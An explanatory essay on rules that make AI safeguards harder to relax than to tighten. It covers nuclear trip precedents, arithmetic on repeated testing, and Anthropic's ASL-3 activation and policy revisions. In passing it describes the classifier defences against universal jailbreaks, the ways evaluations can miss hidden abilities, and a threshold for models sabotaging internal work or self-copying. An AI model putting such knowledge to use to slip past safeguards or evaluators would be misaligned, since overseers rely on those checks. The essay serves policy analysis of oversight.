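# Making it harder to relax AI safeguards than to tighten them

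## What an asymmetric safeguard rule is, and the case for having one

An asymmetric safeguard rule, also called a ratchet, requires more evidence, authority or time to relax a protection than to tighten it. A household circuit breaker, for example, cuts the current automatically, but someone has to switch it back on by hand. Nuclear regulators have required something like this for decades, and since 2023 a number of AI companies have published safety policies under which a dangerous ability in a model triggers stronger safeguards. Those policies are usually fairly clear about how a safeguard is introduced but much less clear about how it can be removed.

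### Frameworks, thresholds and safeguards

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which AI capabilities require which safeguards, and on who decides. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had one by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The frameworks have different names (Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework, Frontier Safety Framework) but share most of their components.

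The central part of such a framework is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it if it can meaningfully help a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, make a known biological or chemical threat. The "Critical" threshold above it covers, among other things, a model that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards on a High model before deployment and on a Critical model during development. Companies check whether a model has reached a threshold by running evaluations, which range from exam-style questions to trials in which people with little training attempt laboratory tasks with the model's help.

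A safeguard is any measure that keeps an AI model's dangerous abilities from doing harm. Some safeguards govern how people use the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, using a second AI system to monitor what users ask, or limiting who gets access. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft, because anyone with a copy can run the model privately and remove its refusal training. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include safeguards on deployment and eleven cover the security of the weights, though only nine have capability thresholds.

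### The parts of an asymmetric rule, and where it can apply

The trigger is the event or finding that tightens a safeguard. The release condition is what someone must show, and who must agree, before the safeguard relaxes. The same condition is weaker when the product team judges whether it has been met than when a board or an outside body does.

An asymmetric rule can apply to the safeguards on a single model. The company puts protections on the model and later has to decide whether to remove them. Sometimes it adds them as a precautionary activation, which means it acts because it cannot rule out a danger, without waiting for anyone to show that the danger exists.

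The rule can also apply to the text of the framework, since a ratchet on individual models does not stop a company from loosening the framework's commitments. A framework's amendment rule sets out how the framework may change. A non-regression clause commits the company to keeping later safeguards at least as strong as present ones. A competitor clause can allow loosening, because it makes a commitment depend on what rival developers do. A company can also leave the text alone and adopt a narrow reading, interpreting a commitment so that it does not apply to the case at hand. A quiet relaxation is a weakening of a safeguard or commitment that the company does not announce or explain.

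Other systems respond to requests in real time, such as a filter that blocks a chatbot's answer, or a permission system that stops an AI agent (a model that acts on a computer by itself) from deleting files. These systems decide in seconds, mostly without human involvement. Relaxing them often means granting verified access, where the company lifts a safeguard for certain users after checking who they are or what they need.

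### The reactor trip

The model example comes from nuclear power. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* describes a reactor protection system as an array of sensors, wires and relays that monitors conditions in the plant. When the sensors detect a problem, the system sends a signal that drives the control rods fully into the core within a few seconds, which stops the chain reaction. Engineers call this a trip, or a scram. Nobody has to approve it, and an operator can also start one by hand.

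Under IEEE Standard 603, a standard for reactor safety systems from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a protective action can start automatically, but the safety systems can't return to normal without an operator. Lauron (2023), of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), quotes the clause on completion of protective action in full in *NRC Staff response to Question re*. Once a protective sequence has started, automatically or by hand, it "shall continue until completion", and "Deliberate operator action shall be required to return the safety systems to normal." The clause still allows operators to intervene deliberately during the sequence.

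A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.55a(h), gives the standard legal force. The NRC (1998) drafted the rule to make the 1991 edition mandatory for future plants and voluntary for existing ones. According to the NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), applications filed on or after 13 May 1999 must now meet the standard, while plants with construction permits from the three decades before that date may follow an older one, IEEE 279. IEEE 279 also has a clause on completing a protective action.

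The NRC's *Appendix 7.1-B Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std 279* (2015), which its reviewers use for the older standard, applies the asymmetry to the details of a plant's protection system. Reviewers check the logic diagrams for "seal-in" features, which hold a protective action in place until it has finished. Plants sometimes need a bypass, a setting that suspends a protective function during certain operations. Only qualified staff with the control room operator's permission may reach the bypass controls, but an operating bypass must be removed automatically, without the operator's involvement. Where a plant has several possible trip settings, the system must automatically select the stricter one whenever conditions call for it. If the trip system loses power or someone disconnects it, it should normally fail in the tripped state.

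The same guidance has two qualifications that also apply in other fields. First, seal-in can wait until the system has confirmed that the protective command is valid, so a momentary signal from one sensor need not lock anything. Second, for many safety functions other than the trip, the safe state on failure is for the component to stay as it is, so it is not always obvious which direction gives more protection.

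For example, in 2023 Holtec, a company designing a small reactor, asked the NRC whether one function, the isolation of a charging line, would be allowed to reset itself in some scenarios. Holtec wanted this for safety, because in certain very severe accidents the automatic reset would let a method of cooling the core begin without waiting for an operator. According to Lauron, the staff replied that a reset before the action was complete, or without a deliberate operator action, would not meet the clause. Holtec would have to request an exemption and justify it, and the NRC would then consider what other protection the design offered.

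The nuclear arrangement has the same layers as the AI one, and each layer requires more authority than the last. An operator can reset a tripped reactor, but only the regulator can exempt a design from the clause, and changing the standard for everybody takes a published rulemaking. In December 2025 the NRC proposed adopting the 2018 edition, and it took comments until 17 February 2026. In a September 2026 timeline, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) gave 30 October as the date for the final rule.

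An operator can reset deliberately but without good grounds, and the clause on completion sets no standard for what the operator must know first. This gap had been apparent at the Salem plant in New Jersey, where Unit 1 failed to trip automatically on 22 February 1983 and again on 25 February, and operators had to trip it by hand, according to the NRC's *Issue 75*. The cause was the same both times, so the reactor had gone back into service with the fault still in it. Afterwards the NRC required plants to describe how they analyse an unscheduled shutdown and determine that restarting is safe, and to have the means of recording the data needed for a diagnosis before restart. These requirements added a need for evidence to a rule that already had a good trigger and a named person to release it.

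### The argument from costs and errors

Costs and harms alone do not justify an asymmetric rule. Let c be the cost of keeping a safeguard on for a month, in lost sales, slower answers and customers turned away. Let H be the harm that would follow if the model is dangerous and the safeguard is off, and let p be the chance that the model is dangerous. The safeguard is worth having when p × H exceeds c, or when p is greater than c/H. If c is $1 million and H is $1 billion, p must be greater than one in a thousand.

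A threshold this low is enough to justify precautionary activation, since nobody needs proof of danger to think the chance is greater than one in a thousand. It also makes release demanding, because testers must bring their estimate below one in a thousand before the safeguard is no longer worth keeping. But the same threshold applies in both directions. If p drifted from just above it to just below it, a decision-maker should switch the safeguard off that day, and switch it on again if p drifted back. A ratchet, which makes safeguards harder to relax than to tighten, therefore needs some further justification.

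Irreversibility is one such thing, but only when the company cannot take back the decision to relax. A harm that nobody can undo is otherwise just a large H. Publishing a model's weights is an irreversible decision, because the company cannot recall the copies. Suppose that keeping the weights private costs $1 million a month for the next year, that publishing a dangerous model would do $10 billion of harm, and that p is one in a thousand. Publishing now carries an expected harm of $10 million, against $12 million for a year of caution, so publishing is better on the simple sum. Now suppose that a better test, due in a month, will show whether the model is dangerous. Waiting for it costs $1 million, plus a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying for the other eleven months. That is about $1.01 million in all, compared with $10 million for publishing now. Economists call the gain from keeping a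 choice open its option value.

Tightening needs no such margin, because a company that tightens by mistake can reverse itself after the next test. The argument is weaker for a request filter, because the company can switch it back on at will, so removing it by mistake does harm only in the meantime. Even so, a needless filter produces complaints within days, whereas a missing one may go unnoticed until somebody has misused the model.

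A separate problem is that the company deciding whether to relax a safeguard bears all of c, while much of the harm H would fall on other people. If the company expects to bear a tenth of the harm, its threshold will be ten times too high, and it will want to relax the safeguard at a one-in-a-hundred chance of danger when the right figure is one in a thousand. The company usually also chooses when to retest, which test to use and when to stop. It will retest models under expensive safeguards, but not models whose safeguards it has just removed. Even honest testers using an unbiased test will then tend to err towards release, because they keep looking for safeguards that are unnecessary and not for ones that were wrongly removed. Incentives can also run the other way, since a company may fear lawsuits or have a safety team with the power to reopen a case. This is therefore a reason to expect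 pressure towards release, not proof that any given company has yielded to it.

Repeated testing makes this worse. Suppose a model is dangerous, and the company tests it every month with a test that gives a false all-clear 5% of the time. The chance that all twelve tests in a year are right is 0.95^12, or about 54%, which leaves about a 46% chance of at least one false all-clear. If a single all-clear is enough to lift the safeguard, that is also the chance that the company lifts it by mistake during the year.

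That matters more if the company then stops testing. If it keeps testing every month and restores the safeguard at the next bad result, the model runs without it for about 0.6 months of the year on average. If it stops testing once it has the result it wanted, the average rises to about 3.3 months.

The obvious remedy is to require two all-clears in a row. A year of monthly tests contains eleven pairs of neighbouring months, each with a 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, chance of both tests being wrong. Those chances add up to 2.75%, or about 2.6% after allowing for the overlap between pairs. The added delay is modest. If a safe model gets its all-clear 90% of the time, the average wait for release rises from 1.1 months to 2.3. A less visible drawback is that people may hesitate to apply a safeguard they expect to be hard to remove.

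All of this assumes that the errors are independent, so that a wrong result in March makes a wrong result in April no more likely. A flawed test breaks the assumption. Suppose the 5% does not come from monthly bad luck. Suppose that there is a 5% chance that the test is simply blind to the danger, and that otherwise it never errs. Any single test still gives a false all-clear 5% of the time, but the year looks quite different:

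| Chance of wrongly lifting the safeguard within a year | Errors independent | One flaw shared by every test |
|---|---|---|
| One all-clear is enough | 46% | 5% |
| Two in a row required | 2.6% | 5% |

When both tests share a flaw, the second all-clear adds nothing, because a test that is blind to a problem will miss it both times. The 5% figure is only an example. If the chance that the test is blind is really 30%, the chance of wrongly lifting the safeguard is also 30%, and repeating the test won't reveal this.

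It is a realistic worry that repeated tests of an AI model will share the same flaw. Holden Karnofsky (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, points out that a model that seems to lack an ability in testing might show it if the testers prompted it differently, trained it further or gave it more tools. Testers who miss the right prompt the first time will probably miss it again when they repeat the test.

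Nuclear engineers call this problem common-cause failure, and Salem is an example. The reactor had two trip breakers so that it could still shut down if one failed. Both failed on both days because poor maintenance had worn out the same kind of relay in each. In response, the NRC required many plants to add a second mechanism that opened the breakers automatically in a different way, and required all plants to test their different trip mechanisms independently. The NRC notes that the 2018 edition of IEEE 603 has a clause, absent from the 1991 edition, requiring designers to address common-cause failures. The equivalent for an AI safeguard would be to take the second all-clear from a different kind of test, preferably run by different people.

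### If-then commitments

The idea of a trigger came into AI policy through what Karnofsky calls if-then commitments. Karnofsky worked on the idea with METR in 2023, and the 2024 primer explains it to a wider audience. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to get them ready. These commitments are attractive partly because people can agree on them while disagreeing about how soon dangerous AI will arrive. The safeguards are required whenever the capability appears, and if it never does, the developer has agreed to little more than some testing.

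Karnofsky details one "tripwire", the ability to advise a malicious person interactively until that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In footnotes, he describes someone with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months, and says "substantial" might mean more than 10%. If a model has this ability, the developer may deploy it only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.

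The primer also covers how to detect when a model has reached a tripwire. The ideal experiment would test whether novices with a laboratory and the model could make the weapon, with a control group working without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky describes substitutes: trials with harmless stand-ins for the dangerous material, trials in which a human expert plays the part of a future model, and question sets. The questions are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is probably a long way from the tripwire. Developers can also leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest that the ability is near, before it is clearly present. Both the easier questions and the buffer make the trigger err towards tightening safeguards.

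The primer has much less on removing safeguards than on adding them. A developer may end a pause once the safeguards are in place, and Karnofsky suggests that a red team (people who try to break the protections) should certify them only after trying and failing to break them. But these are conditions for releasing the model. The primer doesn't explain what a company would have to show, or to whom, before removing a safeguard that the tripwire had required.

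The one exit it describes is an "escape clause", which Karnofsky suggests early voluntary commitments could include to keep careful developers from losing to careless ones. The clause would allow a company to stop complying if someone outside the commitments is close to building more capable models. Under METR's suggested wording, which Karnofsky quotes, the developer would first have exhausted other ways of reducing the risk. It would also ask the US government for its views and tell its employees, its board and the authorities openly that its work was no longer safe. These are serious conditions, but they concern what rivals are doing, so a company could meet all of them while its own model was as dangerous as before.

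In many cases, a more reassuring result on the test that triggered a safeguard is not enough to lift it. When a model does well on an easy question set, the company can no longer rule out that the model could help build a weapon, but it does not yet know that the model can. Running the same questions again will not settle this, so the company needs a harder and more expensive test that the trigger did not require. Karnofsky also thinks it will probably never be possible to rule out completely that a given model has a tripwire ability. If release required complete certainty, then, no safeguard would ever come off. A workable release condition has to state how much doubt may remain and who is entitled to accept it.

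The companies' own frameworks are structured similarly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* sorts the contents of twelve frameworks under nine headings, including capability thresholds, security of the weights, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development. Nine of the frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain them for halting development. None of the headings is for lifting a safeguard. Individual frameworks may cover this, but it was not common enough for METR to list. All twelve have provisions for updating the framework itself, so a company whose framework has no conditions for lifting a safeguard can use those provisions instead.

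## Anthropic's precautionary safeguards for Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, under stricter protections than it had used for any earlier model, though it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic also said under what conditions it might remove the protections, but in 2026 it promised instead to keep them at least as strong.

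Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. All its earlier models ran under ASL-2, the baseline. ASL-3 adds defences against misuse and against theft of the weights by criminals, terrorists and other non-state attackers. The capability threshold that triggered ASL-3 in this case concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them.

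### Why Anthropic could not rule the danger out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force at the release, put the burden of proof on the company. To keep a model at ASL-2, Anthropic had to show that it was unlikely to reach the threshold, even after improvements that outsiders could make to the finished model. Anthropic had to map how an attacker might use the model and produce strong test evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Testers had to try hard to draw out those skills, using versions without safety training, and forecast how far results might improve before the next round of testing. If Anthropic could not make this case, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

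Claude Sonnet 3.7 had passed in February 2025, although it did somewhat better than its predecessors on tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic then decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. It wanted to have the protections ready before they became necessary and to start finding their faults.

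Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the new models covers about ten kinds of CBRN test, including virology tasks, knowledge questions and attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one of these tests, a controlled trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The trial tested only written plans, so it could not show whether anyone would succeed in a laboratory. The groups were also so small that only a large difference between them could be distinguished from chance.

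Opus 4 was clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some tests, particularly those on acquiring viruses, and some outside experts told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Other results were more reassuring. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* reports Anthropic's finding that Opus 4 and the smaller model released with it still made "critical errors", serious enough to stop many would-be attackers from succeeding. On short computational biology tasks, Opus 4 did about as well as Sonnet 3.7.

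Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* asks whether evidence like this supports the activation. Mixed results are enough to support Anthropic's claim, which Epoch AI quotes, that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". They would be thin support for the stronger claim that Opus 4 could help a novice build a weapon. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, was similarly tentative in an interview with TIME, which Garrison Lovely quotes in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Kaplan said that someone might try to synthesise something like COVID, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

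Anthropic called the decision proactive, and its policy allowed it to use a higher standard than it was sure a model needed. But once the company could not rule out the need for ASL-3, the policy required that standard.

### What the protections consisted of

The main defence against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read what users and Claude write and block a narrow range of harmful information as it appears. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and harmless requests. Although the threshold covers four kinds of weapon, the classifiers at first covered only biological ones.

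The safeguards mainly targeted universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that reliably get past a model's protections on many different questions. Anthropic's experts thought that most of the danger lay in long projects with repeated help from the model, so Anthropic did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula for sarin. Slower monitoring systems checked conversations afterwards, and Anthropic paid outside researchers who reported jailbreaks. It aimed to strengthen the classifiers against each new jailbreak within days or weeks. Vetted organisations could get exemptions from some of the blocking, but Anthropic kept the right to restore it if they misused the exemption.

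Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the files are very large, stealing them would take a long time or create a conspicuous amount of traffic. Another control requires any employee who wants access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Permission expires automatically, so restoring the restriction requires no approval. Anthropic had expected ASL-3 security to occupy 5–10% of its staff, and reported 5.2%.

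### Who could take the protections off

In its announcement, Anthropic committed to continue testing Opus 4 and said it "may remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections" if it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. The fuller report includes the same condition and mentions a return to ASL-2. Neither document sets a date for the conclusion or names a test that would determine it. The word "may" also left Anthropic free to keep the protections even if it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

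The announcement did not specify who would make the decision, but the policy's procedure for assigning a model to ASL-2 would presumably have applied. Staff would have written a Capability Report arguing that the model was far enough from the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, would then have decided whether the argument succeeded. Before acting on their decision, they would have had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold the company accountable, but they would not have needed approval from either. The policy made it "likely", but not mandatory, that the two officials would seek comments from inside and outside experts before a high-stakes decision.

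The same two people could therefore tighten or relax the safeguards, but they needed a convincing case for safety to relax them, and could tighten them just because they found that case unconvincing. The announcement set a slightly looser standard for relaxing them than the policy did. It required only that Opus 4 had "not surpassed" the threshold, while the policy required a model to be sufficiently far below it. A model just short of the threshold might meet the announcement's standard but not the policy's.

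Anthropic appears never to have returned Opus 4 to ASL-2. The log on the policy page of Anthropic (2026), which runs to May 2026, has no entry for such a change. The original doubt also remained. In the summary of its July 2026 model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) still found it "difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes" the threshold for basic weapons. By then it was selling much more capable models under the same kind of protection, so a finding about Opus 4 would have changed little. The protections lasted, but as far as the public record shows, Anthropic never had to decide whether to keep protections that a test had suggested were unnecessary.

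### Lower levels for weaker models

Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and, on the same day, released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2. Sonnet 4 had also improved on Sonnet 3.7, but Anthropic judged that it did not approach the threshold. Releasing Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 did not relax Anthropic's safeguards, because Sonnet 4 had never had the stronger protections and Opus 4 kept them. A relaxation would mean removing safeguards from a model that already had them, or releasing an equally dangerous model with fewer.

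Most of the later changes extended the protections to smaller models. The 2026 models in the table all count as having reached "CB-1", which replaced the 2025 threshold and covers only chemical and biological weapons.

| Model | Release | Protections against weapons misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | ASL-2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | ASL-2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | ASL-3, as a precaution |
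| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | Safeguards for CB-1, including real-time classifiers |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | ASL-3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | ASL-3, plus broader limits on biology research |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | Same as Opus 5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | Same as Opus 5 |

In October 2026, a model in Anthropic's smallest line, Haiku, had the kind of protection that only the company's largest model had needed in May 2025.

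Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 in the same month as Opus 5.5 but without Opus 5.5's broader biology limits, again on the grounds that the model was weaker. It estimated that Sonnet 5.5 was well below Opus 5.5 at developing new weapons and no better than Opus 5, which had not had those limits either. This is consistent with a ratchet as long as the estimate is right. If it is wrong, Anthropic releases a dangerous model with too little protection and never has to announce that it has removed a safeguard. Some of these estimates have weaker evidence than others. For Haiku 5.5, Anthropic ran only automated tests of weapons-related ability and skipped the trials with human experts and participants, on the grounds that the model was not at the frontier.

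### The insider exclusion of 14 May 2025

Eight days before the activation, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. The earlier text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled people who work for a government and already have legitimate access to an organisation's systems. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders.

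The new footnote defines a "sophisticated" insider, regardless of skill, as anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore stopped covering the people best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic still promised robust controls against "basic" insiders, who lack such access.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. The weapons threat it was considering involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to make that possible. Few employees could steal the weights, so Anthropic thought they added little to the risk. ASL-3 security also applied to a second threshold, for models that can do the work of a junior AI researcher. At that threshold, Anthropic was worried mainly about the model sabotaging work inside the company, which could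 happen without anyone stealing it.

The argument about weapons is reasonable on the number of thieves, but one thief can be enough. Anthropic warned in its activation report, published eight days later, that stolen weights would give attackers the unlimited, repeated access that the report's weapons scenarios depend on. If the thief passed the files on, many others would have that access too.

Anthropic had been preparing ASL-3 security under the older text since the release of Sonnet 3.7. It may have changed the text because it noticed during this work that the requirements exceeded what the threat justified, or because it found that it could not meet them in time. The published documents are consistent with either explanation. The relaxation was not entirely quiet, since Anthropic published the new text, a marked-up comparison and its reasons, but its policy page describes the change as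 "a minor revision, amending a footnote".

Lovely's article, published on the day of the release, criticised a different change. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4, the next level up, before it reached ASL-3, but it had since dropped the promise. Lovely asked what a commitment is worth if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. A spokesperson told Obsolete that Anthropic could not simply change the policy at any time, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company later added that the current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise had also included detailed tests to warn when a model was approaching those thresholds.

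The insider exclusion was disputed in November 2025. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that the company was breaking its policy. The policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams, but Anthropic ran Claude in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka argued that a team at one of those companies, with an executive's backing, could get physical access to the machines and copy the weights. Habryka estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. Habryka did not consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless, but objected that it did not match the text of the policy.

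Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed its models, including the cloud. According to Habryka, Clinton then briefly added that the May change addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the 2024 primer on if-then commitments and had since joined Anthropic, also cited the May change and said that this threat was outside the policy's scope.

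That answer works only if "insiders" includes people at other companies. Karnofsky pointed to a US government definition of insider threats that seemed to support this. Habryka had taken the word to mean Anthropic's own staff, and estimated that the wider reading would raise the number of excluded people from perhaps 50–100 to 2,000–3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partner companies had authorised access to the weights. But the footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights", and many more people could have that than have authorised access to the weights themselves.

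The two did not settle their disagreement, though Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. He also took the episode as a reason to put less specific detail in it. By Habryka's account, this reading of the text was narrow, and an amendment that Anthropic had called minor made it possible. Six months after making the amendment, the company used it to answer a complaint about people whom neither the footnote nor the changelog had mentioned.

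### The promise to maintain or improve

The policy no longer includes the 2025 release condition. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, the company promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections for models that can significantly help novices with known chemical or biological weapons. The details may change, but Anthropic says it will keep "equally or more robust measures over time" and publish updates in its Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months. Anthropic first made this promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists it among the commitments that Anthropic makes regardless of what its competitors do.

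The 2025 condition allowed Anthropic to remove Claude Opus 4's protections if the model turned out to be less capable than feared. The non-regression clause sets a minimum strength for the protections on every model with the dangerous ability. A company that weakened its filters because they annoyed customers would break the clause, however good its reasons. Anthropic could still remove protections from a model if it concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, because the clause would not apply.

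Other parts of the document make the promise less firm. The promise appears in a table column that, according to a footnote, only summarises commitments made elsewhere. The section on Risk Reports has a weaker rule. Anthropic will either keep its safeguards as it has described them or report noteworthy changes, generally in the next report. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. Under that rule, outsiders might learn of a weakened safeguard months after the change.

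The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the Risk Reports, so they would normally judge whether a replacement was as robust as the original. The board and the Trust receive the reports after approval. Their approval is needed only when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparing its risks with those from other developers. The Trust can, however, demand an outside review.

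"Equally robust" is also hard to measure. The clause requires new classifiers to be at least as robust as the first ones but gives no method for comparing them. Suppose the 2025 classifiers stopped 95 of 100 known jailbreaks, and a replacement stops 97 of the same 100 but only 80 of 100 newer ones. Nobody can tell whether the replacement is better unless Anthropic also runs the old classifiers on the newer jailbreaks. If Anthropic replaces some of the blocking with closer monitoring, even that comparison will not help, because blocking and monitoring have no common unit.

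Risk can also rise while robustness stays the same. If a filter lets through one dangerous request in a hundred, and the model behind it becomes twice as useful to an attacker, the expected harm from each attempt doubles even though the filter is as robust as before. Anthropic says it expects to keep the risk from novices low, but gives no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting.

The security baseline, "a number of noteworthy security controls", is even vaguer. The clause refers to ASL-3 as Anthropic activated it on 22 May 2025, so its minimum is the standard as it stood after the change of 14 May. Anthropic could therefore keep excluding sophisticated insiders from the standard's scope indefinitely without breaking its promise.

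## How Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was revised, 2023 to 2026

The February 2026 rewrite that introduced this promise also removed Anthropic's best-known commitment, to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It was the fourth of eight revisions to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Some revisions tightened the policy and others relaxed it, and the same amendment rule applies to both.

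### What changed from version to version

Most of the table below comes from the changelog Anthropic keeps at the back of the policy. A change counts as tightening if it adds a trigger, duty or check, and as relaxing if it removes or narrows one. It counts as unclear if the new rule could turn out stricter or looser than the old one.

| Version | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Reaching the autonomy threshold leads to more testing, and no longer automatically to stronger safeguards | Relaxing |
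| 2.0 | Interval between full rounds of tests goes from three months to six | Relaxing |
| 2.0 | ASL-2 security no longer covers distillation (training another model on a model's answers) | Relaxing |
| 2.0 | New threshold for automated AI research | Tightening |
| 2.0 | Written reports on capabilities and safeguards, with internal critique and outside advice | Tightening |
| 2.0 | A general case that a model is far from a threshold replaces tests fixed in advance | Unclear |
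| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states | Tightening |
| 2.1 | Anthropic drops its promise to define the next safety level in advance | Relaxing |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security excludes more insiders | Relaxing |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic removes the commitment to pause | Relaxing |
| 3.0 | Anthropic removes the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work | Relaxing |
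| 3.0 | Promise to maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Tightening |
| 3.0 | Regular Risk Reports, which also cover some unreleased models | Tightening |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer definition of the automated-research threshold | Unclear |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tightening |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons | Unclear |
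| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower automated-research threshold | Relaxing |
| 3.4 | Fewer employees see fully unredacted Risk Reports | Relaxing |
| 3.4 | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | Tightening |

That makes nine relaxations and seven tightenings, but they are not equally important. In 2024 and 2025 the tightenings included new thresholds that could force Anthropic to add safeguards. Since version 3.0 the tightenings have mostly concerned information, such as who reviews a report and what readers learn about the redactions. Several relaxations removed or narrowed provisions that would have forced Anthropic to act.

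An early example is the autonomy threshold, which concerned models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help. In version 1.0, reaching it automatically triggered a higher safety standard. Version 2.0 made it a "checkpoint" that leads to further tests and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic said it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threat was, and it no longer thought abilities at that level called for the ASL-3 safety standard.

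When Anthropic announced the new version of the policy, with its longer test interval, it also disclosed four cases in which it had not met the full letter of the requirements during its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without amending the policy first. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and Anthropic had not designed the tests in one domain to leave the required safety margin. It judged the resulting risk to be minimal. The new version changed the rules behind three of the four lapses by lengthening the test interval, no longer naming tests in advance and dropping the fixed margin.

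Two other changes are hard to find in Anthropic's announcements. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level in advance, on the grounds that capability thresholds do not come in neat groups. The changelog includes this decision, but the policy page's entry for the same day lists only three other changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also required "separate internal reviewers" to look for weaknesses in each draft Risk Report. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises only to solicit internal feedback. This change probably dates from version 3.1, since its changelog mentions a revision to how Anthropic uses internal feedback. On the policy page, Anthropic described two other clarifications and some small style edits.

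The change in who sees unredacted reports matters because Anthropic relies on its employees as a check. An outside review is required only if a report covers a very capable model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Anthropic's own officials, the Board or the Trust decide whether the public version omits too much, and according to the policy, employees who have read the full text can object. Under version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance would have received the full text. Version 3.4 guarantees it to at least 200 people, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says it made the change because some information is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share widely in a growing company.

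Version 3.2 is the clearest case of Anthropic giving up some control. Previously, the company chose outside reviewers in consultation with the Board and the Trust. Now the Trust must approve the choice, and it can ask for a review that the policy would not otherwise require.

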